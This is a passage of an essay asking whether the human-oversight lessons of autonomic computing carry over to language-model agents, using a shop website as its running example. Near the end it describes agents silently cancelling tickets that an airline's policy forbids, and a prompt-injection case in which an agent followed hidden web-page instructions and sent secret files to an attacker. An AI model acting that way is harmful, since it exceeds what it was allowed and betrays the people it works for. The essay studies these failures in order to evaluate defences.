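# Do the human oversight lessons of autonomic computing apply to general-purpose AI agents?

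## What are self-managing computer systems and AI agents?

Autonomic computing is the design of IT systems that configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves under policies that people set. IBM launched its autonomic computing programme in 2001, when companies paid large staffs to install, tune and repair their servers and databases by hand. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) mentions similar projects at other firms, including Hewlett-Packard's Adaptive Enterprise and Microsoft's Dynamic Systems. AI agents, which are newer, are language models (programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code) that work on a person's request over many steps by operating other software.

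Self-managing (autonomic) computer systems and AI agents both do work for which a person, the operator, remains responsible. The operator of an autonomic system is an IT administrator who knows the machines, while the operator of an AI agent is whoever uses it, possibly someone who has never configured a server. The people who built and studied autonomic systems collected advice for operators on how to state goals, delegate, rehearse, intervene, undo and ask for explanations. Whether that advice suits AI agents depends a good deal on how the two kinds of system work.

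### IBM's complaint

The founding document is IBM's manifesto *autonomic computing*, published in October 2001. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, had introduced the idea in a speech at Harvard that March. IBM argued that computing had grown too complex for the people who had to keep it running. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers. Hundreds of thousands of IT jobs in the United States were unfilled, and IBM expected demand for skilled staff to more than double within six years. It also argued that hiring would not be enough, because tightly connected systems needed responses faster than any person could give. Its favourite precedent was AT&T, which automated telephone switching in the 1920s and so met a demand for telephones that would otherwise have exceeded the supply of switchboard operators.

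Some of this was salesmanship, since IBM had products to sell. The manifesto's most startling number, a future need for over 200 million IT workers worldwide, is sourced only to "some estimates". Ganek and Corbi (2003), also writing for IBM in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, rely on vendors and consultants too. They attribute about 40 percent of computer outages to operator error, which they blame on the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, not on poor training. If they are right, the programme addressed operators' mistakes as much as the shortage of operators. That fits a little awkwardly with any plan to have the same operators supervise the self-managing systems.

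The standard definition of autonomic computing comes from two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), whose paper *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* describes "computing systems that can manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators". The word "autonomic" refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. Kephart and Chess list four self-management abilities. Self-configuring systems fit new components into place by themselves, self-optimising systems keep adjusting their own settings to run faster or more cheaply, self-healing systems find and repair faults, and self-protecting systems defend themselves against attacks and spreading failures.

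Their worked example is an accounting system that upgrades itself. It installs five new software modules, and within minutes its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately reverts to the old version. A diagnostic program then reads the log files, takes into account which modules depend on which, and infers that a single module caused all the faults. No person is involved until the program sends a report to a software developer.

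In the manifesto, IBM also said it wanted businesses to be able to instruct their systems in "plainspeak". Its sample instruction was to watch the competition and adjust prices and the supply chain in any market where rivals were winning. The engineers who took up the programme instead had people write formal policies, which the software of the time could execute.

### A website that looks after itself

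A shop might sell through a website that runs on one to ten servers, the computers that send pages to visitors. Adding servers makes the pages load faster but costs more. The shop can also send text-only pages, which load quickly but please customers less.

This site is managed by an autonomic manager, a program that monitors a resource and changes it to keep to a policy. It can add a server, remove a server, switch to text-only pages or restore full pages. These actions come almost unchanged from Znn, a research example about a news site, which the Hasso Plattner Institute describes on its website. In Znn, the choice among them depends on the load, the response time and the owner's business objectives.

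The manager reads the state of the site through sensors and changes it through effectors. For a web server, according to *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008), the readings can include response time, network and disk use, and the load on processor and memory. The changes may be as coarse as adding a server or as fine as altering one configuration setting. Between sensors and effectors runs the MAPE-K loop, in which the manager monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using shared knowledge. The description of the four steps below follows *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a presentation by an IBM director, but the numbers are invented.

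Suppose the policy requires pages to load within two seconds, and at noon on Saturday a promotion brings a surge of visitors. In the monitor step, the manager collects readings and organises them into a situation that may need attention: six servers are close to full load, and pages take 3.2 seconds. The analyse step determines whether something has to change, and here it does because pages are loading too slowly. In the plan step, the manager creates or selects a way to make the change. Adding a seventh server or switching to text-only pages would help, and the policy determines which to use. In the execute step, the manager carries out the plan through an effector, and the seventh server starts. The loop then repeats with new readings. If pages now take 2.4 seconds, the manager adds an eighth server. When traffic falls, the same loop removes the extra servers.

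The K stands for the knowledge that all four steps share. It includes the policy and often a model of the system, which is a simplified description of its parts and the requirements they must meet. The model helps with safety because the manager can apply a planned change to it first and drop the plan if the result would violate a requirement. This check is only as good as the model, and Huebscher and McCann point out that a model always lags somewhat behind the real system. For example, the manager may add a server to fix an overload that ended a minute ago.

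A policy is a machine-readable statement of what a manager must do or achieve. Telford gives a small example, for restarting a program, that requires no interpretation. It has a scope (servers of a certain type), a precondition (the program has stopped while a particular service is still running), a business value (10, used to weigh this policy against others) and a decision (restart the program).

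Policies come in three kinds, which go by several names in the literature:

- An action policy is a rule that states what to do under given conditions, such as "when pages take longer than two seconds and fewer than ten servers are running, add a server".
- A goal policy is a target, such as "pages load within two seconds", and the manager works out how to reach it.
- A utility policy is a numerical ranking of outcomes, so that the manager can compare, say, fast pages on nine servers with slightly slower pages on five and pick the one with the higher score.

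Kephart considered goal and utility policies closer to the spirit of the programme, because with them people describe a desired state and let the system decide how to reach it. But he conceded that most research until then had been on action policies. Telford said in 2004 that most customers were setting parameters by hand or running scripts, which are fixed lists of commands, and were not yet using policies of any kind. The self-managing system of the early papers was therefore mostly a design, and advice about supervising it was partly about something few people had used.

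### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent consists of a language model, instructions, tools and a repeating cycle. The model can produce only text. The instructions are also text, and consist of standing directions from the company that built the product and the user's request. The tools are programs that the agent may operate, such as a web browser, a calendar or a command line (a window in which typed commands control a computer). In each cycle, the model writes out an action, such as a command to list the running servers. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the model's input text. The model then writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or someone stops it.

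Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the programming agent Claude Code, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in 2026. The paper defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. It also quotes a shorter definition by the software developer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Each use of a tool is a tool call. Tool calls are the natural unit for studying agents, and the paper analyses nearly a million of them.

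The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts. The longest turns grew quickly, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls in the wider sample. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic used Claude to sort the tool calls into categories, so the shares are approximate.

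An agent could run the same shop. On Friday afternoon the owner types "keep the site fast this weekend without spending too much", and the agent has access to a command line, the shop's account with the cloud company that rents out the servers, and the owner's email. Like the autonomic manager, it can add and remove servers. It can also shrink the product photos, rewrite part of the site's code, move the site to a cheaper type of server, or email the cloud company to ask for a discount. Engineers call everything a system can do in a given situation its action space. The manager's action space is a list of four actions, but nobody has drawn up such a list for the agent.

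The request is also underspecified, meaning that it leaves open which target, scope or method is meant. "Fast" might mean two seconds or one, "too much" might mean fifty dollars or five hundred, and the owner has not said whether text-only pages are acceptable. An agent can fill such gaps with a guess or stop and ask. Anthropic's researchers had Claude sort the times Claude Code stopped on its own, and 13 percent of those stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

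Despite these differences, both designs work in a cycle. The manager reads sensors and operates effectors, and the agent reads tool output and issues tool calls. Huebscher and McCann think the MAPE-K loop was probably inspired by a textbook by Russell and Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Anthropic's researchers describe their own definition as compatible with the same textbook. These links make the comparison fair to try, but they don't help much with oversight, since a thermostat also fits Russell and Norvig's definition.

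### Where the operator stands

IBM expected people to hand over control gradually. Kephart and Chess thought that automated functions would at first only collect information, then advise, and finally make and act on lower-level decisions as people came to trust them. Ganek and Corbi divide this progression into five levels, from "basic", where staff do everything by hand, to "autonomic", where business policy governs the whole operation. The most important step for the operator is from "predictive" to "adaptive". At the predictive level, the system recommends actions, which staff approve and start. At the adaptive level, the system acts, and staff check whether the service as a whole still performs as promised.

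A person who must approve before the system acts is now called a human in the loop, and one who watches and can intervene is called a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the shop's autonomic manager would display a message recommending a seventh server and wait for the administrator to agree. With a human on the loop, it would start the server, and the administrator would see the change on a screen.

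AI agents offer the same choice. By default, Claude Code's users must approve each action through a permission prompt before it runs. They can switch this off. Anthropic's researchers found that people tend to do so as they gain experience, and that they then interrupt the agent more often while it works. In effect, they move from in the loop to on the loop. In IBM's scheme, a whole organisation would climb from one level to the next as the technology improved, whereas an agent's user can make the same move by changing a setting.

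An operator on the loop needs situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The operator also needs an override, which is any way to stop, correct or replace what the system is doing. The shop's administrator could remove a server by hand, rewrite the policy or turn the manager off. The owner who wrote to the agent on Friday can press a stop button or type a correction, but only if she is looking at the screen on Saturday when the agent decides to email the cloud company.

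Which advice about overseeing the autonomic manager, then, still holds for the agent?

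## What did autonomic computing teach about human oversight, and on what evidence?

Autonomic computing's advice on human oversight amounts to six lessons, drawn from several sources. The largest share comes from *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004) by Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, four IBM employees who feared that automation might make administrators' work harder. Some of the rest is in Kephart and Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, and some comes from critics outside IBM.

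1. Check goals before they take effect. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to magnify any mistake that people made in stating a goal. They wanted the systems to put goals through extra validation and to guard against any that were inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the resources at hand.
2. Delegate gradually, starting with advice. This turns the gradual handover that IBM expected into a rule: administrators should be comfortable applying a system's recommendations before it carries them out alone.
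3. Rehearse changes on copies of the system. No copy is perfect, so administrators need several, along with a way to test whether a rehearsed change had the intended effect on the whole system.
4. Do not depend on constant watching. People stop paying close attention to a system that usually works, and a system that needs a full-time watcher saves little labour anyway.
5. Keep changes reversible and manual control available. Administrators should be able to undo a change quickly, and if a command has no way back they should learn this before they run it. When the automation fails, somebody has to be able to take over.
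6. Let the operator find out what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In normal running a simple picture is enough, but when something breaks the operator may need any level of detail.

All six sound reasonable, but the evidence behind them varies a great deal.

### What the researchers saw

Barrett and colleagues observed the people who ran databases and websites at large computer service centres in the United States. Two researchers went on each visit, which lasted three to five days, and typically shadowed one administrator per day. One took notes and occasionally asked a question while the other filmed. They collected nearly 200 hours of video, which they analysed "to varying degrees".

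The visits were part of a longer programme at IBM. Haber and Bailey report 16 visits to six sites over four years in *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies* (2007). They acknowledge that fieldwork is too labour-intensive to cover many people or days, and more than once an administrator told them they should have come the week before. But fieldwork also catches what people don't report. The administrators' accounts of their own work did not always match what the camera recorded.

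It recorded a lot of caution among administrators, who might spend a week preparing to run a handful of commands. In one rehearsal, reversing the effects of a single missing semicolon took over an hour. The advice on rehearsal and undo (lessons 3 and 5) came directly from observations like these.

The researchers also saw people lose track of their systems. In one case, two servers could not communicate because someone had misconfigured a firewall. Each component had its own management screen, but none showed the whole system, and finding the fault took hours. According to Barrett and colleagues, a simple drawing would have saved that time. Another administrator told them that if people had to understand the whole system before they could operate it, "we are lost". Haber and Bailey met a man who had bought a monitoring tool with his own money. Before he set it up, one of his site's systems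 had been effectively down for two days without anyone noticing.

Hardly any administrators sat and watched a console. They mostly reacted to failures, and some had written scripts that messaged them when a server stopped responding. This is decent support for lesson 4, since it means people were not watching constantly even before the automation arrived.

However, none of the administrators in these scenes was supervising an autonomic system. They typed commands, clicked through graphical tools and ran their own scripts. The closest thing to autonomic computing that Barrett and colleagues discuss is a pair of features in WebSphere, IBM's software for running web applications. One analysed performance and suggested improvements, the other matched up log files from different servers, and neither made changes by itself.

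So the advice for autonomic systems was largely extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues had three reasons for it. An autonomic manager controls many components at once, which makes the overall result of a change harder to predict. Managers may also supervise other managers, which adds layers to search when something fails. An administrator who looks after more of the system will be interrupted more often. In three of the filmed troubleshooting episodes, people already spent about a quarter of their time on side problems, such as finding the person who could grant access to a machine.

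An autonomic manager might, however, be easier to follow than a colleague in one respect. In one episode, staff took a long time to find a fault because a customer had changed something at its own site without the administrator's knowledge. Haber and Bailey therefore advised tool makers to log every change, who made it and why, and an autonomic manager can keep such a log without omissions.

Bianchini, Martin and colleagues at Rutgers University came closer to a proper test. In *Human-Aware Computer System Design* (2005), they gave 21 volunteers maintenance and repair jobs on an auction website, such as upgrading a program or finding and replacing a failed disk. The volunteers made 42 mistakes, 19 of which reduced the amount of traffic the site could handle. The researchers then tried a checking system that takes the affected component out of service, lets the operator change it, and runs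 it in an isolated environment that looks exactly like the live one. The system compares the component's behaviour with that of a similar, untouched component and alerts the operator to any mismatch before the changed component returns to service. It caught 66 percent of the mistakes.

This evidence supports testing changes in isolation, but it has limits. Fourteen of the volunteers were graduate students with little experience of running services. The method also has nothing to compare against when a change is meant to make a component behave in a new way. Kephart and Chess had suggested a similar method, testing new components in place alongside trusted ones, because they thought it "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as real ones.

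Bianchini and colleagues also surveyed 51 database administrators, and only 16 percent tested their actions on an exact replica of the live system. The elaborate rehearsals that IBM filmed were probably better than normal practice. At least one of the filmed administrators worked under contracts with heavy penalties for downtime, a strong reason to be careful. Even so, rehearsal is the best supported of the six lessons, as long as a person makes the change.

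### What came from cockpits and control rooms

The best evidence for lesson 4, and for the part of lesson 5 about taking over by hand, is older than autonomic computing. It comes from aviation and from process control, the running of chemical works, power stations and similar plants. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is a five-page review of other people's studies and has no new data.

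She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him from the system. The designer can't automate everything, so the operator keeps the remaining tasks, which are usually to monitor the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

Operators fail at monitoring because, according to the studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms are broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

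Even an operator who never tired could not check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed the computer to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors at once. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

Taking over fails for a different reason. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators on manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Operators normally take over when something is wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average, but automation tends to leave them out of practice.

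Bainbridge's remedies take time or reduce efficiency. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually and hiding the problem. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide at a pace and by methods that the person can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

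Researchers still use Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes its problem worse. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied the term to human factors engineering itself, the discipline concerned with how people work with equipment.

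Barrett and colleagues draw on the same tradition as Bainbridge, though they do not cite her. The three questions in lesson 6 come from Wiener's 1989 report on airliners with computerised cockpits. Gradual delegation follows the "degrees of automation" of Sheridan, who wrote on how people supervise automated systems. The point that operators become complacent once they trust a system comes from Endsley, who studied situation awareness. The finding that automation reduces the operator's work in quiet periods and adds to it in a crisis comes from Parasuraman and colleagues.

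They left out Bainbridge's least welcome point. If skill fades without practice, gradual delegation slowly leaves the operator unable to take over. Lessons 2 and 5 therefore conflict, and the IBM guidelines include nothing like her suggestion that operators take manual control for a period in every shift.

Barrett and colleagues themselves questioned how much of this carries over to computer systems. They wrote that much was known about keeping people aware of automated control systems, but less about doing so for computer systems in general. In *System Administrators in the Wild!*, a 2010 talk at a conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Haber recalled the flight engineer, the third person in the cockpit, who looked after an airliner's equipment until automation replaced the job in the 1980s. Haber doubted that corporate computing could be automated in the same way,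 because all aircraft of one model are much alike, change slowly and stay in service for decades, while companies' systems differ from one another and keep changing.

The half-hour limit on attention should hold anywhere, because it depends on people, not on the machines they watch. The advice on manual take-over is less certain to apply elsewhere, because it assumes a plant that stays the same long enough for an operator to master it.

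### What nobody had tested

Lesson 1 rests on reasoning alone. Kephart and Chess argued that a single policy governs a lot of behaviour, so a mistake in it spreads widely, and that its effects are indirect, so people will struggle to trace them back to it. Barrett and colleagues added that high-level policies introduce a new kind of error, a misunderstanding between person and computer, unlike the mistyped commands and skipped steps of conventional administration. But they hadn't observed such a misunderstanding, because the administrators they filmed weren't giving their systems goals.

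The best example is an invented one in *Autonomic Computing: Freedom or Threat?* by Fink and Frincke (2007), two researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A self-managing system buys internet capacity for an online shop. Its policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the expected peak in visitors, estimated from the trend over the previous seven days. After a slow week, the system may cut capacity, and the policy makes no allowance for a holiday rush or an item that suddenly becomes popular.

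I think the example is strong evidence for the danger the lesson describes, since the software does just what its policy requires and the shop still suffers. But it casts doubt on the remedy. Validation software can reject a goal that contradicts itself or needs more servers than the company owns, but the shop's policy has neither fault and still isn't quite what the owner wanted. For cases that validation misses, Kephart and Chess would have the system rely on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior", but they don't explain where a program would get them.

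Lesson 2 is in a similar position, at least in its later stages. Barrett and colleagues offered it as "one possibility" in a short paragraph. Nobody had followed administrators from advice to full automation and recorded whether they handed over control at the right moments, or whether their comfort with a system's advice was a good sign that it could act alone.

### How much of it industry built

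IBM followed the first part of lesson 2 in its own products. *A DB2 That Manages Itself?* (Lohman, 2004) describes the self-managing features of DB2, IBM's database software. In 1999 DB2 gained a program that recommended indexes, the lookup tables that speed up searches. By 2002 it could also set about 36 of its nearly 150 configuration parameters from the administrator's answers to seven questions, such as whether quick recovery mattered more than fast searches. A health monitor sent alerts and suggested fixes, and could apply the fixes if the administrator asked.

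The next release was to go further and gather database statistics automatically in the background. Lohman, who worked at IBM, wrote that the administrator "retains ultimate decision power", and a line later that the longer-term goal was "complete automation". Most of the products he could cite were tools that advised the administrator.

Outside IBM's product lists, it was hard to tell what autonomic computing existed. A slide in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) collects phrases about it from the web, including "not a product", "shipping now" and "years off". Fink and Frincke took for granted that autonomic systems would come, and cited an expert who expected wide use within ten years. They also reported that a speaker at a 2006 conference feared administrators would resist out of distrust, worry about their jobs and reluctance to give up hands-on control.

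In his 2010 talk, Haber said that after nine years IBM was still not selling any "autonomic" systems, although it had improved and automated many parts of its software. That year Simon Dobson and colleagues reviewed the field in *Computer*, the magazine that had published Kephart and Chess, and also found many achievements but the original vision unfulfilled. The lessons about supervising such systems were therefore never tested in wide use, though nobody showed them to be wrong.

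Research continued under the name "self-adaptation", which covers software that changes itself as conditions change. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) drew on a survey of 113 practitioners. About a third of them regularly ran into difficulties, and another 40 percent sometimes did. Weyns and colleagues report that practitioners want humans on the loop. A person who takes part in every adaptation becomes a bottleneck, so people should supervise instead, to make the system trustworthy and prevent its misuse.

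This agrees with lesson 4 and, unlike the IBM field study, draws on people who have worked with such systems. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because twenty researchers drafted the guidelines in two 90-minute conference sessions, from survey answers the team had already sorted into categories. None of the published categories is about supervision. The closest are "user involvement", with four mentions, and "human-machine interaction", with one. The preference may well be common in industry, but the survey doesn't establish how common. It also measures what practitioners find workable, which may not be what catches errors.

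Haber's explanation for the slow progress was that companies run computers to serve human goals, and nobody writes those goals down in a form that a machine can read. Even well-written IT policies contain terms that someone has to interpret and sometimes negotiate with users. He called autonomic computing "AI-complete", meaning that it would have to wait for systems that truly understand human language, and he did not expect it soon. The shop owner who typed her Friday request to an agent was relying on a system that understands language, or at least on something that people now use as if it did.

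## What changes when the possible actions cannot be listed in advance?

Most of the six lessons are easier to follow when somebody knows beforehand what the system can do, as the administrator of the shop's autonomic manager does. The site can run one to ten servers with either full or text-only pages, which makes 10 × 2 = 20 configurations. The manager has four actions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five actions, though some are impossible, such as those that remove a server when only one is running. A short program can try every sequence on a model of the site.

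The administrator can even make fewer checks, because each new configuration depends only on the current one and the action taken. Checking 20 × 4 = 80 cases therefore covers every sequence the manager could produce. If none of the 80 leads from an acceptable configuration to an unacceptable one (such as no servers or an eleventh), then no sequence of any length that starts from an acceptable configuration can reach an unacceptable one.

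These checks do not account for visitor traffic, so a configuration that works on a normal Saturday may fail in an unexpected rush. Kephart and Chess predicted in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that testing would be particularly hard in large systems, where designers would struggle to anticipate the environment. But the administrator knows the worst that the manager can do, which is to serve text-only pages from a single server on the busiest day of the year, or to pay for ten servers on the quietest.

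The owner who typed the Friday request can't work out the agent's worst case this way. The agent has a command line, which accepts any text, and one command can write a new program and run it. The command's effect may therefore depend on text that did not exist when the rules were written. This matters more than the number of possible commands. The 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard allow about 3.6 × 10³⁹ commands of 20 characters, but the computer would reject nearly all of them as gibberish.

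The same command can also be harmless or destructive, depending on the state of the system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from git, the tool programmers use to keep past versions of their code. The command `git reset --hard` can throw away changes that a programmer has not yet recorded as a version, but it is harmless if there are no such changes. The command `git push` copies code to another place, which is routine if the destination is the team's private store and a leak if it is public.

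### Three ways of checking in advance

Testing every action is the natural method for the manager, and the 80 cases take hardly any time. A tester can only try a sample of the agent's possible actions. Reading each program before it runs is not a full substitute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish, and later mathematicians extended the result to practically any other question about what a program will do. Many individual programs are still easy to check. A checker can also refuse every program it can't work out, which is safe but blocks a lot of harmless work.

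A successful test may not stay valid for long. Suppose a tester watches the agent delete a folder of old product photos and finds no harm, because the site has stopped showing them. A month later a designer puts the photos back on the home page, and the same command now breaks it. The autonomic manager's state is one of 20 configurations, but the effects of the agent's commands depend on everything on the computer and in the accounts it can reach.

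The next method is to list what is allowed. For the manager, this is the list of its actions. For the agent, somebody has to write rules that pick out the acceptable commands. Claude Code has allow-rules for this purpose, and a command that matches one runs without a permission prompt. A rule can be narrow, such as one that covers only the command that runs the shop's own tests, or very broad. The rule `Bash(python:*)` covers any command that starts Python, an interpreter that runs whatever code it receives. Python code can delete files, contact other computers and start further commands, so this rule in effect allows everything.

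According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had interpreter rules, which the company considers essentially equivalent in practice, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic does not say what the 5 and 43 percent are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, 48 percent of users had allowed almost any command, including nearly everyone who wrote a rule. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, the figure for all users is about 24 percent. Anthropic also published the numbers in an announcement that an automatic reviewer would replace most permission prompts, a change the numbers help to justify. While the reviewer is on, the software ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.

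One would expect an agent with permission to run one script to soon write another that the permission doesn't cover. The user can then approve each new script, which few people do carefully, or widen the permission until it no longer restricts much.

The remaining option is to list what is forbidden. The owner might forbid the command that deletes files, but a Python program can delete the same files without using it. A list of forbidden commands covers only the methods its author thought of. Forbidding the effect works better, because if the operating system denies access to a folder, no command can delete what is in it.

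The order in which rules are applied also matters. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that surrounds an agent, allows each proposed action, denies it or asks the user. It applies some denials before the ordinary rules so that a careless allow-rule cannot override them, and limits set for one task take priority over broader permissions. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination.

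But a command's effects depend on the situation. To apply its ban, Anthropic's reviewer, a model that classifies actions as acceptable or risky, has to establish whether the destination of a `git push` is public, private or trusted. Before a `git reset --hard`, it checks what the command would discard. Anthropic acknowledges that the reviewer does not eliminate risk. The reviewer has to judge each case, whereas the older method was to look the action up in a list.

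### Is the difference only one of degree?

A reader of Kephart and Chess might object that the shop's manager is an unfairly simple example. They described the lower-level parts of an autonomic system as "relatively limited and hard-coded", but they expected higher-level parts to pursue objectives such as "find a reputable message translation service" instead of following fixed behaviour. The system would look for suppliers, negotiate with them, replace any that failed and settle the details "on the fly". Nobody could have listed such a system's actions in advance either, even though it would not have needed a language model.

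In practice, a list of possible actions can also be too long to check in time. Researchers on self-adaptation call a system's options its adaptation space, and the standard example in *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) is again a website that changes its number of servers. Other systems have far more options. *A Framework for Enhancing Performance and Handling Run-Time Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2014) includes a robot with eight attributes, among them speed, video quality and type of radio link, and 8,640 possible configurations. One application in *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (2023) had 13,500 options. Analysing all of them for one decision took around two hours, but the system had to decide again after every 100 requests. The researchers used machine learning to narrow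 the options before analysing them.

Some self-managing systems already had too many options to test before each decision, but those options could still be listed. In *Lifelong Dynamic Optimization for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), the possible plans are all the combinations of values that the settings can take, so an engineer can calculate how many there are before the system runs. The engineer can also rule out any option in advance, and the planner cannot add new ones. Taking two hours per decision is a problem of speed. In the system with 13,500 options, all of them were analysed beforehand to provide a comparison for a faster method.

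The objection is right about the vision of autonomic computing, but the systems that IBM and others built mostly had short action lists or only gave advice, so the people who wrote the lessons had nothing more open-ended to observe. The objection is also right that the language model does not cause the difference. A model whose only tools are the manager's four actions has the same action space as the manager. Researchers have also built a manager that writes its own commands, and its possible actions cannot be listed in advance either.

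### A language model inside the manager's loop

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), most of them at Microsoft, reused Kephart and Chess's title and added the question *Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* They ran their tests on Sock Shop, a demonstration online sock shop made up of many small programs that each handle one job, such as the catalogue or payments. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing such programs, starts and restarts them.

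The researchers put a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in charge of each part they tested. In a traditional autonomic manager, engineers build the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps separately. Here a planner and an executor did all four. The planner wrote Kubernetes commands, including the ones for taking readings, and the executor ran them and returned the results. The planner then either declared the goal met or tried again. A second model could take a larger goal, such as faster responses across the whole site, and divide it among these agents.

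The agent for the catalogue succeeded in all 21 runs on simple instructions, such as "run three copies of the catalogue", and in 13 of 15 on small goals that needed some planning. It did worse when the researchers deliberately caused faults. It correctly judged whether something was wrong 74 percent of the time, found the cause in half of the valid cases and fixed the problem in a quarter. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each task three times and graded the results by reading the logs. Much stronger models have since replaced the one they tested.

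How the agents failed is more useful now than their pass rates. In one run, the researchers asked the catalogue's agent to bring processor use below 30 percent of the limit. The agent cut the program's processor allowance, and the program stopped working. In another, it tried to speed up the catalogue by editing a different service's settings, which had no effect. When the higher-level model was in charge, all six attempts to reduce delays succeeded, but only one of six attempts to reduce processor use did, partly because of the same mistake with the processor allowance. The shop's manager could not have made either mistake, because none of its four listed actions changes a processor allowance or another service's settings.

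But the freedom to write commands also let the agents do things nobody had programmed, and they usually corrected their own faulty commands.

The agents depended on hints about Sock Shop that the researchers had written into their instructions. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents*, removed those hints and had the agents learn the system by exploring it. One model set tasks that went from easy to hard and from observing to acting, and the successful solutions became a library of skills. Performance improved, mostly in the early rounds, and each of the three trials cost less than $10. The design lets the agents change things freely where there is a test environment and limits them to observation elsewhere, which is close to IBM's advice to start with systems that only collect information. But this was a small prototype,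 and the researchers measured improvement in only one of the trials.

Researchers in self-adaptation were slow to take up language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, found so little about them in the field's leading conferences and journals that they surveyed neighbouring fields instead. They list possible uses at every step of the MAPE-K loop, from turning log files into structured data to having several models with different roles discuss a plan. Parashar (2025), in *Autonomic Computing Rebooted*, welcomes agents because they can replace "a static rules-bound process" with one that adapts. He also warns that such systems inherit AI's problems with trust, explainability and accountability. Static rules limited the autonomic manager, but they also let an administrator know in advance what it could do.

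### Giving the agent fewer actions

The owner could replace the agent's command line with four tools, one for each of the manager's actions. The agent would then have 20 configurations again, and the 80 checks would work. But it could no longer shrink the photos, fix the site's code or ask the cloud company for a discount, and the owner presumably wanted an agent for tasks like these.

Customer service is a more realistic middle case. An airline's agent may have tools for booking, changing and cancelling reservations, each with a few named arguments, such as the reservation number. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied such an agent on a benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With an inexpensive model, 78 percent of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the agent left the database in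 the wrong state, for example by cancelling a ticket that was not eligible for cancellation, and no tool reported an error.

Their remedy was four small programs, or gates, that run before any change to the database. One checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and blocks a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. Each gate is an action policy, as in autonomic computing, but it blocks actions instead of prescribing them. It requires a rule that a program can check using the request and the current records.

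Such rules are hard to write correctly. One gate produced almost all the improvement, and all 161 calls it blocked should have been blocked, compared with only 5 percent of the calls that another gate blocked. Reddy and colleagues also designed the gates to let an action through if a gate crashes, so that faulty gates would not block legitimate work.

Some rules depend on more than the request and the records. Sending an email to an outside address may be fine if it summarises a public document, but it may be a leak if the agent has also read a confidential file and a web page with hidden instructions to send that file out (an attack called prompt injection). The call to the email tool looks the same in both cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a checker that records every message, tool call and result, and which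 of these could have influenced others. A policy can then block any outgoing email that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

In one experiment, an agent built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials, despite instructions not to leak data. With FORGE running, it sent them in none. FORGE's decisions on the customer-service tasks typically took less than a millisecond, so a checker of this kind can keep up with an agent, unlike Bainbridge's human monitor, who could not keep up with a computer.

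Both groups measured how many tasks the agents completed with and without the restrictions:

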